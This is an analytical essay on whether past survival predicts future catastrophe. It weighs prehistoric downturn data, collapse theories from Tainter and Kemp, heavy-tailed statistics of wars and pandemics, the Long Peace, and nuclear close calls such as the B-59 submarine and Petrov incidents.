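Populations may learn from crises even if states don't. Riris and colleagues tested this with 30,000 years of prehistoric evidence from 16 regions, ranging from the Arctic to the tropics.

The researchers used radiocarbon dates as a stand-in for population, reasoning that more people leave behind more charcoal, bones and seeds for archaeologists to date. For each region they fitted a curve of steady growth, simulated it 1,000 times, and looked for periods when the actual number of dates fell below the simulated range. They found 154 such downturns. Drought was the most common cause they could identify, though 65 downturns had no clear cause.

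They then scored each downturn for resistance, which is high if activity fell only a little, and for resilience, which is high if activity had nearly returned to its earlier level by the end. Activity fell by more than half in about a third of cases. It recovered to at least 90% of its earlier level in about 40% of cases. The median downturn lasted 98 years.

Of the factors Riris and colleagues examined, the frequency of downturns had the strongest link with both resistance and resilience, accounting for about 46% of the variation in resistance scores and 29% in resilience scores. Farmers and herders had more frequent downturns than foragers. Riris and colleagues suggest that farming made people more vulnerable to downturns, but that repeated exposure made them better at coping. They speculate that survivors learned about their land during hard times, and that the networks through which neighbouring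 groups shared knowledge grew stronger.

The finding is weaker than the headline suggests because of how frequency was measured. Each downturn's frequency score is its place in the region's sequence divided by how long it lasted. If a region's third downturn lasted 30 years, its score is 100 per thousand years. If it lasted 300 years, the score is 10, although the population had been through the same number of earlier shocks. Short downturns therefore score higher, and they also have less time to become deep, so some link between "frequency" and resistance would probably appear even if nobody had learned anything.

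Survivorship bias is also a problem. Riris and colleagues excluded regions with no downturns, and a population that died out or left for good in its first downturn could never have a second. Regions with many downturns are therefore ones where people had already recovered from earlier ones. Radiocarbon dates also can't show whether a community recovered or newcomers took over its empty fields.

Single sites offer some support for the optimistic view without these complications. *Bucking the trend* (Plunkett and Swindles, 2022) uses several kinds of environmental evidence, dated partly by volcanic ash, to reconstruct land use at a remote upland site in the north of Ireland. People kept living there through the climate swings of the last thousand years, although researchers would expect people to leave such a marginal place during a bad century. This is only one site, but it is a good reason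 not to assume that every past drought or cold spell brought down a society.

Even if Riris and colleagues are right, the populations they call resilient often took several generations to recover. They also measured human activity, not government or trade, so a region could count as resilient after losing its state, cities and writing. Their result is a reason to expect people to survive, but it is little evidence about whether institutions will.

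### Do complexity and inequality build fragility?

Surviving a crisis can also leave a society weaker. The economics blog Noahpinion (2014) gives the example of the accounting scandals at the energy company Enron, which the United States got through by passing a law that may have harmed its capital markets for years. It also suggests a model in which a country's institutions suit its early problems but become less suitable as new ones arise. China's Qing dynasty was very good at defeating horse nomads but could not fend off industrial sea powers. In a model like this, a country's chance of surviving the next crisis can fall while its lengthening record of survival makes observers more confident.

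Some archaeological evidence suggests that repeated shocks do not always build resilience. Kemp and his co-authors describe the Pueblo farmers of the American south-west, whose population, maize farming and towns shrank in crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Just before these collapses, populations recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks than they had earlier. The first farmers of Europe show the same pattern. Ecologists call this slower recovery "critical slowing down" and treat it as a warning that a system is close to a tipping point.

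In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the best-known theory of growing fragility, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, specialists, soldiers and rules. The first additions are well worth the resources they use, but later ones use more and achieve less, until the society needs nearly all its resources just to maintain itself. A bad harvest or an invasion that it could once have absorbed then brings it down. Roman emperors, for example, paid for a larger army and bureaucracy by reducing the silver content of their coins from about 98% under Augustus to a few per cent by around AD 270.

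This theory reverses the usual lesson of past survival, because each solved crisis leaves behind an institution that somebody has to pay for. It is hard to test, though, since nobody has a good measure of complexity's benefits. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, try to put it into mathematics. If x is an empire's territory and t is the time since its peak (negative before the peak and positive after it), they suppose that territory changes at the rate

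r x (1 − e^(αt)).

Here r governs how fast the empire expands and α how fast the burden of running it grows. The empire peaks when the bracket turns from positive to negative, and then it shrinks. The curve fits all fourteen empires tested, from the Mongols to Napoleonic France. For Britain, the fitted burden grows by about 7% a year, close to the growth of the Colonial Service from about 1,000 officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

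This is weak support for Tainter. Under the equation every empire declines, and all fourteen had already declined, so the exercise could not have contradicted the theory. Roman and colleagues also smoothed away sudden losses that they thought were artefacts of record-keeping. One of these, the Portuguese empire's loss of 90% of its area between 1820 and 1822, was real, because Brazil declared independence in 1822. In the British case, about 7,000 of the Colonial Service posts date from after 1947, so they can hardly have helped cause India and Pakistan to leave the empire that year.

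Unlike Tainter, who attributes collapse to complexity, Kemp attributes it to inequality. In *Goliath's Curse* he describes states as "Goliaths", hierarchies that a few people hold together by force. He argues that these people compete for status and take more and more from everyone else, which leaves the rest of the population with little reason to defend the system when drought, disease or invasion comes. One of his examples is Çatalhöyük, a settlement in Turkey where people lived in similar houses and ate similar food for about a thousand years. Economists estimate from the remains that inequality then doubled within three centuries, and the settlement was empty a few centuries later. Wismayer reports that Kemp sees signs of rising inequality before almost every collapse.

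Rising inequality is evidence of coming collapse only if it was less common in societies that went on to last, and Kemp's list of collapses doesn't show how common it was in those societies. The western Roman empire was extremely unequal late in its history, but large agrarian states were very often unequal, including during the centuries when they thrived. There is also little evidence about people at the bottom of society. *Goliath's Curse* (2026), Peace Magazine's review of Kemp's book, mentions his admission that 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the historical record.

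Kemp also argues that size makes states fragile. Kirkus Reviews' review of his book, *Goliath's Curse*, quotes his figures for how long states last, 326 years on average but 155 for the largest. But Ciliberti's 168 empires were also large states, and they lasted 298 years on average, so the result seems to depend heavily on which states one counts as large and how one dates their end. The Irish Times' review (2025) admires the book's power but finds it "a little too sure of itself". It also calls Kemp's remedies, such as citizens' assemblies, too vague to inspire much confidence, though that objection doesn't affect whether his account of past collapses is correct.

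Neither Tainter nor Kemp has shown that fragility inevitably builds up, and some states reformed and lasted. Tim Lenton, one of Scheffer's co-authors, told the University of Exeter that some past societies pulled through crises and lived much longer, but had to "reinvent themselves in the process". On that view, a society's resilience depends on whether it changed in response to its last crisis, which a count of the crises it survived doesn't measure.

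### From many regions to one world economy

The 0.3% or 0.5% a year from the studies of empires shouldn't be used as the risk of global collapse. The figure is too high because many of the endings counted were coups or changes of dynasty, which Kemp would like to separate from true collapses but hasn't yet. More importantly, the world, unlike an empire, has no neighbours.

Other societies survived each of the regional collapses. When Greeks began to write again, they adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians, whose cities had survived the Bronze Age crisis. Constantinople preserved Roman law and Greek books after the west lost its emperors. As the Maya cities emptied, some people could move to places that still had food and rulers. A global collapse might leave no intact societies to take in refugees or restart trade, so recovery could take longer than in any of these cases.

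People in past empires could also fall back on farming more easily, because most of them already grew food for a living and a village could often carry on without a king. Today only about a quarter of the world's workers farm, and many of them rely on bought fuel, fertiliser and seed. Kemp compares modern civilisation to a ladder whose rungs break off as people climb, so that a fall from the top is much worse than a fall from lower down. The Irish Times reports that he thinks a plague as deadly as the Black Death would probably break today's society, although the Black Death did not break medieval Europe.

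That is speculation, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Fourteenth-century doctors didn't know what caused plague, whereas scientists today can identify a new germ within days. They also had Covid-19 vaccines within about a year, much faster than most earlier vaccines. Countries whose crops fail can buy grain from the other side of the world, and governments and charities send food to those that can't pay. Copies of useful knowledge exist in almost every country, so no single fire could erase it the way the burning of the palaces erased writing in Greece. But no modern society has lost a third of its people within a few years, so neither Kemp's fear nor the optimists' confidence has been properly tested.

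Trade and travel let countries help one another, but they also let trouble spread. According to Resilience, Scheffer's co-authors point to Covid-19 and the financial crisis of 2007–2008 as cases in which connections amplified a shock, and suggest that instability in a superpower could set off a chain of failures across borders. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the size of the shock. A drought in one country is much less dangerous when others can send food, but if several major exporters lose their harvests at once, every importer is in trouble.

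A simple calculation illustrates how much depends on these links. Imagine a world of ten regions, each with a 3% chance of collapse in any decade. If they fail independently, the chance that most of them collapse in the same decade is about 1 in 7 million. If they are so tightly linked that one failure always brings down the rest and all ten share a single fate, it is 3%. The regional base rate is identical in both worlds. (If any region could start the chain by itself, and the ten dangers were otherwise independent, the chance would be about 26%.)

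Data on past states can't show which of these is closest to the truth, and they don't cover the period that matters most. The 324 states in Scheffer's study date from before 1800. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) explains that the team left out later ones partly because they still exist and partly because modern states work in fundamentally different ways. Scheffer nevertheless told the University of Exeter that modern societies can't expect to be immune to the forces that brought down earlier ones. He may well be right that scarcity and a sense of unfairness still cause unrest. But we can't estimate the probability of global collapse from that, because we would need to know how often worldwide economies fail and only one has ever existed.

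## Does a long quiet period show that great wars and pandemics have become rarer?

No worldwide economy has ever collapsed, but wars and pandemics have killed millions of people many times. We can count these events and compare their sizes, so we can test the claim that the risk has fallen. Great powers have not fought each other directly since the Korean War ended in 1953, and no pandemic since 1918 has killed people as fast as that year's influenza did. How strongly these quiet periods support the claim depends on how much death tolls vary from one war or pandemic to another.

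### A few events cause most of the harm

In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare, enormous events account for much of the total harm. Human heights don't follow this pattern, because nobody is ten times as tall as average. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines an America where heights have the usual average but a heavy tail. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring these people one by one would find long runs of tiny people, then a giant who drastically changed the average.

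Suppose one disaster happens every year. It has a 90% chance of killing 1,000 people, a 9% chance of killing 100,000 and a 1% chance of killing 10 million. The true average is about 110,000 deaths a year, and 100,000 of those come from the largest disasters. But a 50-year record has about a 60% chance of containing none of the largest, and its average will be around 10,000, one eleventh of the true average. If the record contains exactly one, its average will be about 210,000, nearly twice the true average. These errors balance out over many records, but someone with a single short record will usually underestimate the danger.

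If 50 years with one great war or pandemic come before 50 years with none, yearly deaths fall by about 95%, even if the risk has not changed. The years since 1945 could be such a quiet stretch, because they follow the deadliest war in history.

### The Long Peace

The historian John Lewis Gaddis coined the term "Long Peace" in 1986 for the four decades in which the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided war with each other. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out in *After the Hemoclysm* that he meant a relative peace, since those decades also had many civil wars and devastating limited wars. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the idea famous in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), where he argues that many kinds of violence have declined. His argument about war rests on the Long Peace and on a "New Peace" after the Cold War. Mueller, who collects failed prophecies of doom, has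 long argued that people increasingly see war as a stupid way to settle disputes.

Pinker knew about heavy tails. He thought a war that killed 100 million people was extremely unlikely, but "not astronomically unlikely". The disagreement is about whether such wars have become less likely.

The absence of great-power war since 1953 is some evidence that great wars have become rarer. On one common count, great powers used to fight each other about twice a century. At a steady risk of 2% a year, the chance of avoiding such a war for 73 years is 23%. If the risk had fallen to 0.4% a year, the chance would be 75%. The long peace is therefore about three times as likely if the risk fell fivefold as if it stayed the same. This evidence is slightly stronger than the evidence that ten clean years gave for the careful driver over the reckless one.

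### Could the Long Peace be luck?

Clauset tested this with 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003, taken from a database called the Correlates of War. Battle deaths range from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. His model comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied the statistics of war. New wars start at random, about one every two years on average, and their sizes follow a power law. This means that the probability of a war with x battle deaths is proportional to

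x^(−α).

For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the best estimate of α is 1.53. On that curve, wars above a given death toll are only about 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that toll. The model makes the constant-risk assumption by keeping both the rate of new wars and the curve fixed over time, and it fits the recorded wars well.

Clauset then simulated alternative histories. He kept the years in which the wars began but gave each war a size drawn at random from the recorded sizes, so a war was as likely to be large after 1945 as before. He called a war "large" if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. In the real record, 19 large wars began between 1823 and 1939, one every 6.2 years, and only five between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years. Yet 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as quiet as 1940 to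 2003.

He also calculated how long the peace would have to last before chance became an implausible explanation. If large wars continued at the post-war pace, that would take about 100 years from 2003. Even with no large wars anywhere, it would take only a few decades less.

The 62% figure makes the Long Peace look more ordinary than it is, because it includes quiet spells at any point in the 181 years. Optimists have a reason to focus on 1945, when nuclear weapons arrived. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random across the whole period, there would be about a 10% chance of five or fewer beginning in the last 64 years. But the quiet spell starts just after the Second World War broke out, which is where someone hoping to find a decline would divide the record.

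Failing to detect a decline also doesn't show that there wasn't one. Large wars came about half as often after 1940 as before, which is what we would expect if the risk had halved. Clauset accepts that the risk may have changed, though he thinks a dramatic change is unlikely. His model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, or about 25% over 50 years. If the rate has halved, the 50-year figure is about 13%, so a third world war would still be a serious possibility even if the optimists are right about the trend.

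Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a much longer record. Their list has 565 conflicts with more than 3,000 deaths, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans to the war against Islamic State. It counts civilians as well as soldiers, and includes civil wars and the killings under Stalin and Mao. To the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths they fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme events. The chance that a conflict exceeds the threshold by more than w deaths is

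(1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. They estimated ξ at about 1.5. Far out on that curve, conflicts ten times as deadly are only about 4.6 times as rare, so each step up in size adds more to the expected death toll than the step before. With no upper limit on size, the average would be infinite.

Since a war can't kill more people than exist, Cirillo and Taleb capped the curve at the world's population, then 7.2 billion. They also scaled up past death tolls to match that population. For conflicts with at least 145,000 scaled deaths, the average under the capped curve was about 37 million, compared with 18 million for the conflicts on record. With other minimum sizes, the average under the curve was 1.9 to 2.9 times the recorded one. The recorded average may therefore be too low by about half or more, for the same reason that most 50-year records were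 too low in the invented example.

Taleb and colleagues found no trend in the timing of large conflicts since 1500. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average. At a constant rate, the chance of 60 years without one is about 52%, so such a gap is unsurprising. Scaling death tolls for population, however, shortens the average interval to 35 years and lowers the chance to 18%. Taleb's later book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), repeats the conclusion that the risk of violent conflict has not been decreasing.

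The answer therefore depends largely on whether we count deaths or the share of the population killed. Clauset objects to dividing by world population, because that would make sense only if doubling Canada's population made a war in Yemen deadlier. He adds that the population has grown so fast that this method almost always produces a decline. His objections are a good reason not to use shares to study what causes wars, but the share killed matters more for whether civilisation could survive. The Second World War killed about 73 million people, or 3% of everyone alive, and the same number of deaths today would be under 1%.

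Older estimates of the share of humanity killed are unreliable, though. Cirillo and Taleb's largest share is 19%, for China's Three Kingdoms wars in the third century. Historians have put the toll of China's An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century at 13 million, based on tax censuses. But the rebellion may have reduced the number of tax collectors as well as taxpayers, so the true figure could be a tenth of that. When Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to 10% of the conflicts above their threshold, the tail stayed heavy in more than 99% of 100,000 trials. This makes the heavy tail credible, but it can't show whether chroniclers exaggerated more in some centuries than in others.

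The political scientist Bear Braumoeller did find trends, but they are not very reassuring. Braumoeller (2021), in *Only the Dead*, reports that countries started conflicts at a rising rate for nearly two centuries, and that the rate fell only after the Cold War. He found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate. In an article from Ohio State's Mershon Center, he says that "nothing has changed" in the process that produced both world wars.

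Braumoeller and Clauset each compared the sizes of wars before and after 1945 and could not reject the hypothesis that one curve fits both periods, but this doesn't show that the distribution stayed the same. With only about 50 wars after 1945, an estimate of α, the exponent that sets how quickly wars become rarer as their size increases, can easily be off by 0.1 or 0.2. They could well have missed a rise in α from 1.5 to 1.7, which would have made wars with over 10 million battle deaths about six times rarer relative to wars with over 1,000.

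### Evidence of a change around 1950

Spagat and colleagues think the Correlates of War database makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. For that period, it includes only states that Britain or France recognised. It lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and it shows China at peace until 1884, decades after the Opium Wars. It also begins just after the Napoleonic Wars, so it leaves them out.

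They instead use Project Mars, which covers 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, each with at least 500 battlefield deaths. It includes civil wars fought between regular armies, such as the American Civil War. The rate of new wars dropped sharply after 1950. The drop remains when they count only wars of above-median size, and it is clearer when they divide deaths by world population. Two earlier studies using methods suited to heavy-tailed data also identified a change in 1950, although one also found evidence of a change in 1910 and possibly in several other decades.

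Spagat and colleagues' historical explanation is the Korean War. North Korea failed to conquer the South, then American-led forces failed to conquer the North, and everyone involved suffered terribly. Afterwards the United States, the Soviet Union and China competed fiercely but mostly avoided direct attempts to overturn the status quo. Spagat and colleagues suggest that American leaders had hardly considered limited war before Korea.

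This is good evidence that conventional wars have become less common, but weaker evidence that the largest ones have. A war can be above the median of a list that starts at 500 deaths and still be tiny beside a world war. Part of the decline probably also reflects the end of colonial conquest, which has little bearing on what great powers might do to each other. Military medicine also lowers the death counts, because many soldiers who would once have died of their wounds now survive. Spagat and colleagues treat the lives saved as part of the decline, which makes sense for measuring harm, but better field hospitals don't make a war less likely to spread.

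The war in Ukraine doesn't break the pattern of the Long Peace. Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 has killed hundreds of thousands of soldiers by most estimates, far more than Clauset's threshold for a large war. But at the post-war pace of one large war between states every 12.8 years, we would expect about two to begin between 2004 and 2026. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program also counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. These were mostly small, so their record number is weak evidence about the risk of an enormous war.

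### Four centuries of epidemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled a list of 476 epidemics since 1600. To study their sizes, they used only those up to 1945, since vaccines and effective treatments cut many later ones short. That left 395, with known death tolls and durations for 182. They measured an epidemic's intensity as the yearly number of deaths per thousand people in the world. The influenza of 1918–1920 scored 5.7, based on 32 million deaths. (That is under 2% of humanity, well below the common estimates of 3% to 6%.)

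A generalised Pareto distribution fits these intensities too, with a shape parameter (ξ) of 1.40. In the tail, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. The curve covers diseases as different as plague and influenza, and it hardly changed when the researchers randomly altered every historical figure by up to 50%.

Marani and colleagues, unlike Clauset, let the rate of new events vary over time, because the yearly number of epidemics varied ninefold. They estimate that the chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza has ranged from 0.11% to 0.89% a year since 1600. At the rate of new epidemics around 1918, one this intense would occur once in 181 years on average, compared with about once in 880 years at the rate between 2000 and 2019. A model with a constant rate gives once in 235 years for the whole period.

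These figures incorporate the *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). Marani and colleagues originally estimated the current rate of such pandemics at once in 400 years, about twice the corrected rate.

The nearly fivefold fall since 1918 rests on little data. On the fitted curve, an epidemic has about a 1-in-285 chance of reaching the intensity of 1918. The two estimates therefore imply about three new epidemics every two years around 1918, and about one every three years recently. The recent estimate is based on only six or seven epidemics in two decades. It also assumes that the curve for sizes still holds, although medicine has changed enormously since 1945. The data exclude HIV/AIDS, which has killed more than 40 million people, because it is still active.

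The fall might not last either. Marani and colleagues cite evidence that new infectious diseases emerged increasingly often between 1940 and 2000, partly because of environmental change. If the current rate of new epidemics tripled, an epidemic like the one in 1918 would occur about once every 290 years.

Covid-19 was uncommon but not wildly improbable on this curve. Using the official death count up to mid-2021, Marani and colleagues put its intensity at 0.33 and expect an epidemic at least that intense about once in 129 years. The World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which implies an intensity of nearly 1, expected about once in 250 years. Without lockdowns and other restrictions, the intensity could have been higher, perhaps eight times the official figure in some countries. Marani and colleagues estimate a 17% chance of an epidemic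 that intense in a 100-year lifetime, or 44% if the rate of new epidemics triples.

Covid-19 showed how misleading the preceding century could be. As of 2019, no new respiratory virus had killed more than 10 million people within two years since the 1918 pandemic. On Marani and colleagues' figures, this was weak evidence that modern medicine had made such a pandemic impossible.

### Extrapolating beyond the largest disaster

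The argument from past survival uses only the fact that global collapse has never happened. The sizes of smaller disasters also show how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. The table extends Clauset's curve to bigger wars, assuming that new wars start as often as before. The last column shows how the results change if α is two standard errors higher or lower.

| Battle deaths in one war | Chance in the next 50 years | Range |
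|---|---|---|
| 16.6 million (Second World War) | 21% | 7% to 49% |
| 100 million | 9% | 2% to 29% |
| 800 million (a tenth of humanity) | 3% | 0.6% to 14% |

(Clauset's own figure for a war on the scale of the Second World War is slightly higher, about 25%, because he averages over many possible curves.)

No war in the 181 years he studied killed a tenth of humanity. If that were all we knew, the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule would give a 22% chance of one in the next 50 years. The curve gives 3%, so the record of smaller wars is much more reassuring than the absence of a war that large. But a 3% chance of losing a tenth of humanity is still very high by the standards people apply to bridges or aeroplanes.

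The estimate becomes less reliable the further it goes beyond the largest recorded event. A death toll of 800 million is nearly 50 times the battle deaths of the Second World War, and no data show whether the curve holds at that size. Other heavy-tailed curves fit the recorded wars about as well as a power law but fall faster at extreme sizes. If one of those curves is right, the true chance is lower than 3%. There is also a practical reason to expect a faster fall, which is that a war that has devastated the main combatants may run out of soldiers and weapons before it reaches remote countries.

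Marani and colleagues extrapolated in this way to pandemics far worse than any in their data. In a conference summary from before the correction, they estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's population would come more than once in 12,000 years on average, even if a vaccine became available within a year. Such a pandemic would be nearly 90 times as intense as the worst in their data. The corrected curve gives an average interval of a little over 20,000 years. But the calculation treats a disease that kills more than half of humanity in a year as simply a larger version of the 1918 influenza. Whether such a disease is possible depends on biology and on how people would respond, and a curve fitted to much milder epidemics contains little information about either.

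If poor transport and weak weapons limited the size of past wars, the curve could also understate how large a future war could become. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war in ancient Italy could not have harmed anyone in Australia, whereas a war in the Middle East could now grow into a world war, fought with weapons that could kill everyone.

Even if forecasters knew exactly how likely a death toll of any given size was, they would still have to judge how large a loss the world economy could absorb before they could estimate the probability of global collapse. The largest losses that economy has faced so far were a few per cent of the population. Medieval Europe withstood the Black Death, but a modern economy might break down after far smaller losses if the dead included the people who run its power stations and ports.

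## What do nuclear close calls add to the record?

The calculations with 81 quiet years assumed that there had been no close calls, meaning incidents that could have led to catastrophe but did not. The history of nuclear weapons includes many. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but false alarms, accidents and crises have, on some accounts, nearly started a nuclear war. A close call is awkward evidence because it shows both that the danger was real and that something stopped it.

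### A submarine and a satellite

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island. On or around 27 October, the US Navy found a Soviet submarine, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to force it to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew had been out of contact with Moscow for two days and weren't sure whether war had started.

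*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) summarises two versions of what happened next. In the famous one, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and war may have been averted only because another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to permit the launch. In the other, which comes from a later interview with the submarine's communications officer, Arkhipov helped calm the captain, but the crew never came close to firing on purpose. Sources also disagree about whether the officers could have fired without an order from Moscow.

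People who managed the crisis disagreed just as widely about the overall danger. Kennedy told an aide that the odds of war had been "somewhere between one out of three and even". Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compares this with the estimate of Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, who put the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100. The two men may have meant slightly different things. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, reports that Kennedy was estimating the chance that the Soviets would go to war, and that Bundy made his estimate 26 years later. Neither knew about the torpedo when he gave his figure, and Scouras thinks the submarine incident could support either figure, depending on which version one believes.

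The peaceful outcome is only weak evidence for Bundy's estimate over Kennedy's. If the chance of war was 42%, the middle of Kennedy's range, peace had a probability of 58%. On Bundy's figure it had a probability of 99%, which is only 1.7 times as high.

The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, puts the number at five. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had no hard evidence that the warning was false, but he judged that it was, because the system had been running for only a few months and he thought it illogical for the United States to start a war with five missiles. The satellite had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

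Lundgren writes that Petrov told his superiors the alarm was false, against standard procedure, while Baum and colleagues write that he declined to report it. The bigger disagreement is about what would have happened if he had passed the alarm on as genuine. Lundgren's initial guess is a 40% chance of nuclear war. In 2006 the Russian mission to the United Nations said that neither country could have decided to launch on data from a single system, because commanders would have looked for confirmation from radar and other sources. The mission had an obvious interest in saying so, but Petrov was not the last person who could have stopped a launch, and the radars would have found nothing.

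### Luck or safeguards?

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said of the Cuban missile crisis's peaceful end, "We lucked out, absolutely lucked out." Hatfield (2013), in *Luck in war*, contrasts this remark with a later defence secretary's praise for Western courage and resolve. Historians have moved some way towards McNamara's view. Early accounts, many of them by Kennedy's friends and staff, described brilliant crisis management. Newer accounts, according to Morgan (2023) in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, describe a dangerous draw that owed much to last-minute compromise and good luck.

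A 2014 report from the London institute Chatham House extended this view to the whole nuclear age, concluding that the world "has, indeed, been lucky" and that individuals had several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. *Too Close for Comfort* (Aghlani, 2015), by one of the report's co-authors, counts 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which somebody nearly used nuclear weapons through error or miscalculation.

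Another co-author, the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, has gone furthest in treating luck as a subject for research. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that people overestimate how far anyone can control nuclear weapons, and that this overconfidence is dangerous. A common defence of deterrence is that nuclear weapons frighten leaders into being careful. Pelopidas uses French documents on the Cuban crisis to dispute the assumption that this fear appears automatically wherever there are nuclear weapons. If some leaders were not afraid, or if the outcome depended on things that no leader controlled, a peaceful ending does not prove that they managed the crisis well.

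Those who credit deterrence, such as the think tank Defense Priorities, argue that nuclear war is always possible but highly unlikely because everyone expects it to be terrible. According to *How to think about nuclear crises* (2019), supporters of this theory believe that nuclear weapons suppress the temptation to escalate at every level of a crisis. In *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), the French strategist Bruno Tertrais reviews 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and finds that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were, with rare exceptions, prudent and careful.

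The Cuban missile crisis contains good evidence for both sides of the argument. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to attack any Soviet missile site that shot down an American U-2 spy plane. When one did so on 27 October, killing the pilot, Kennedy held back, infuriating his military. Fidel Castro urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to launch a nuclear strike first, but Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles instead. The restraint Kennedy and Khrushchev showed under that much pressure suggests that the danger had made them careful.

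On the same day, however, another U-2 got lost near the North Pole and strayed deep into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters went to escort it home. Because of the crisis, the American planes carried nuclear missiles instead of ordinary ones. Hellman quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's judgement that the only remaining control on those weapons was the discipline of the individual pilots. The Soviet fighters never reached the U-2, for reasons unrelated to Kennedy's caution.

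Deterrence works mainly by changing what people choose to do, so it gives less protection against mistakes. Baum and colleagues identify 14 ways in which a nuclear war could start, and 11 of them involve a mistake, such as a false alarm or a crisis that escalates further than anyone intended. Believers in deterrence can reply that fear of a needless war also makes officers check alarms carefully. Such checks ended several American alarms. In 1979 somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape into a working computer, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites, found no sign of an attack, and ended their emergency conference after six minutes.

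The two sides often describe the same event in different words. An outcome was lucky if it depended on something nobody could count on. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that things might have gone differently with someone else on shift, since his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders. If he was right, the Soviet Union was lucky that he was on duty. But if nine out of ten officers in his position would also have distrusted a five-missile attack, then human judgement was a fairly reliable safeguard, though an informal one. We can't test how other officers would have acted that night. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* points out that scholars still disagree about what caused the First World War, and explaining why a war did not happen is harder.

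### What counting adds

Because the individual cases are so disputed, another approach is to count them. Baum and colleagues compiled 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear war, which they think may be the largest such collection. One of these, the Second World War, did become nuclear, which leaves 59 incidents without nuclear war in the 72 years from 1946 to early 2018.

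By the rule of three, 59 incidents without a war give a 95% upper bound of 3/59, or 5.1%, on the chance that any one incident leads to war. Incidents happened at a rate of 59/72, or about 0.82 a year. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound on the yearly risk:

(59/72) × (3/59) = 3/72 = 4.2%.

Multiplying the frequency of incidents (59 in 72 years) by the upper bound on the risk of war from each one (3/59) gives 3/72, or 4.2% a year. The rule of three gives the same bound from just the 72 years without nuclear war. If historians found another 59 incidents, the frequency would double, the bound on the risk per incident would halve, and the annual bound would still be 4.2%. So the number of close calls alone is no reason to think that nuclear war is likelier than we would estimate from the 72 years without one, or to have confidence in the safeguards.

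There is no clear rule for what belongs on the list of nuclear close calls. It includes the Cuban crisis, but also the Islamic State's attempt to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. Another entry is a night in 1962 when a bear intruded at an air defence site in Minnesota, setting off the wrong alarm in Wisconsin and sending pilots running to their nuclear-armed planes. Chatham House (2022) acknowledges that people disagree widely about what counts as a near miss. The list also has too many American cases, because the United States is more open about its mistakes than other nuclear powers.

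How far each incident got is evidence about the risk of nuclear war. Hellman compares each year without one to a coin toss that came up tails. Someone who sees only the results can't tell whether the coin fell straight onto tails or teetered on its edge first. He also gives the example of Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had a perfect safety record until July 2000, when a tyre burst on the runway, ruptured a fuel tank and started a fire that brought the plane down. Concorde's tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of other airliners', and more than one failure in ten had punctured a tank. Anyone who had looked at these partial failures could have seen that the perfect record was misleading.

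To see how this affects an estimate, suppose three barriers stand between an incident and a nuclear war. An operator has to believe the alarm, a commander has to pass it on, and a leader has to order a launch. Here are two invented histories, each with 59 incidents in 72 years and no war.

| | Stopped by the operator | Stopped by the commander | Stopped by the leader | Estimated yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
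| History A | 59 | 0 | 0 | 0.3% |
| History B | 39 | 10 | 10 | 1.2% |

The estimates use Laplace's rule for each barrier separately, which means adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to its record. In history B, the operator let through 20 of 59 incidents, the commander 10 of 20 and the leader none of 10. The chance that an incident gets past all three is then 21/61 × 11/22 × 1/12, or 1.4%. In history A it is 1/61 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.4%. (Nothing has ever tested the commander or the leader in history A, so the rule puts their chance of failing at one half. Better knowledge of either could change that estimate a great deal.)

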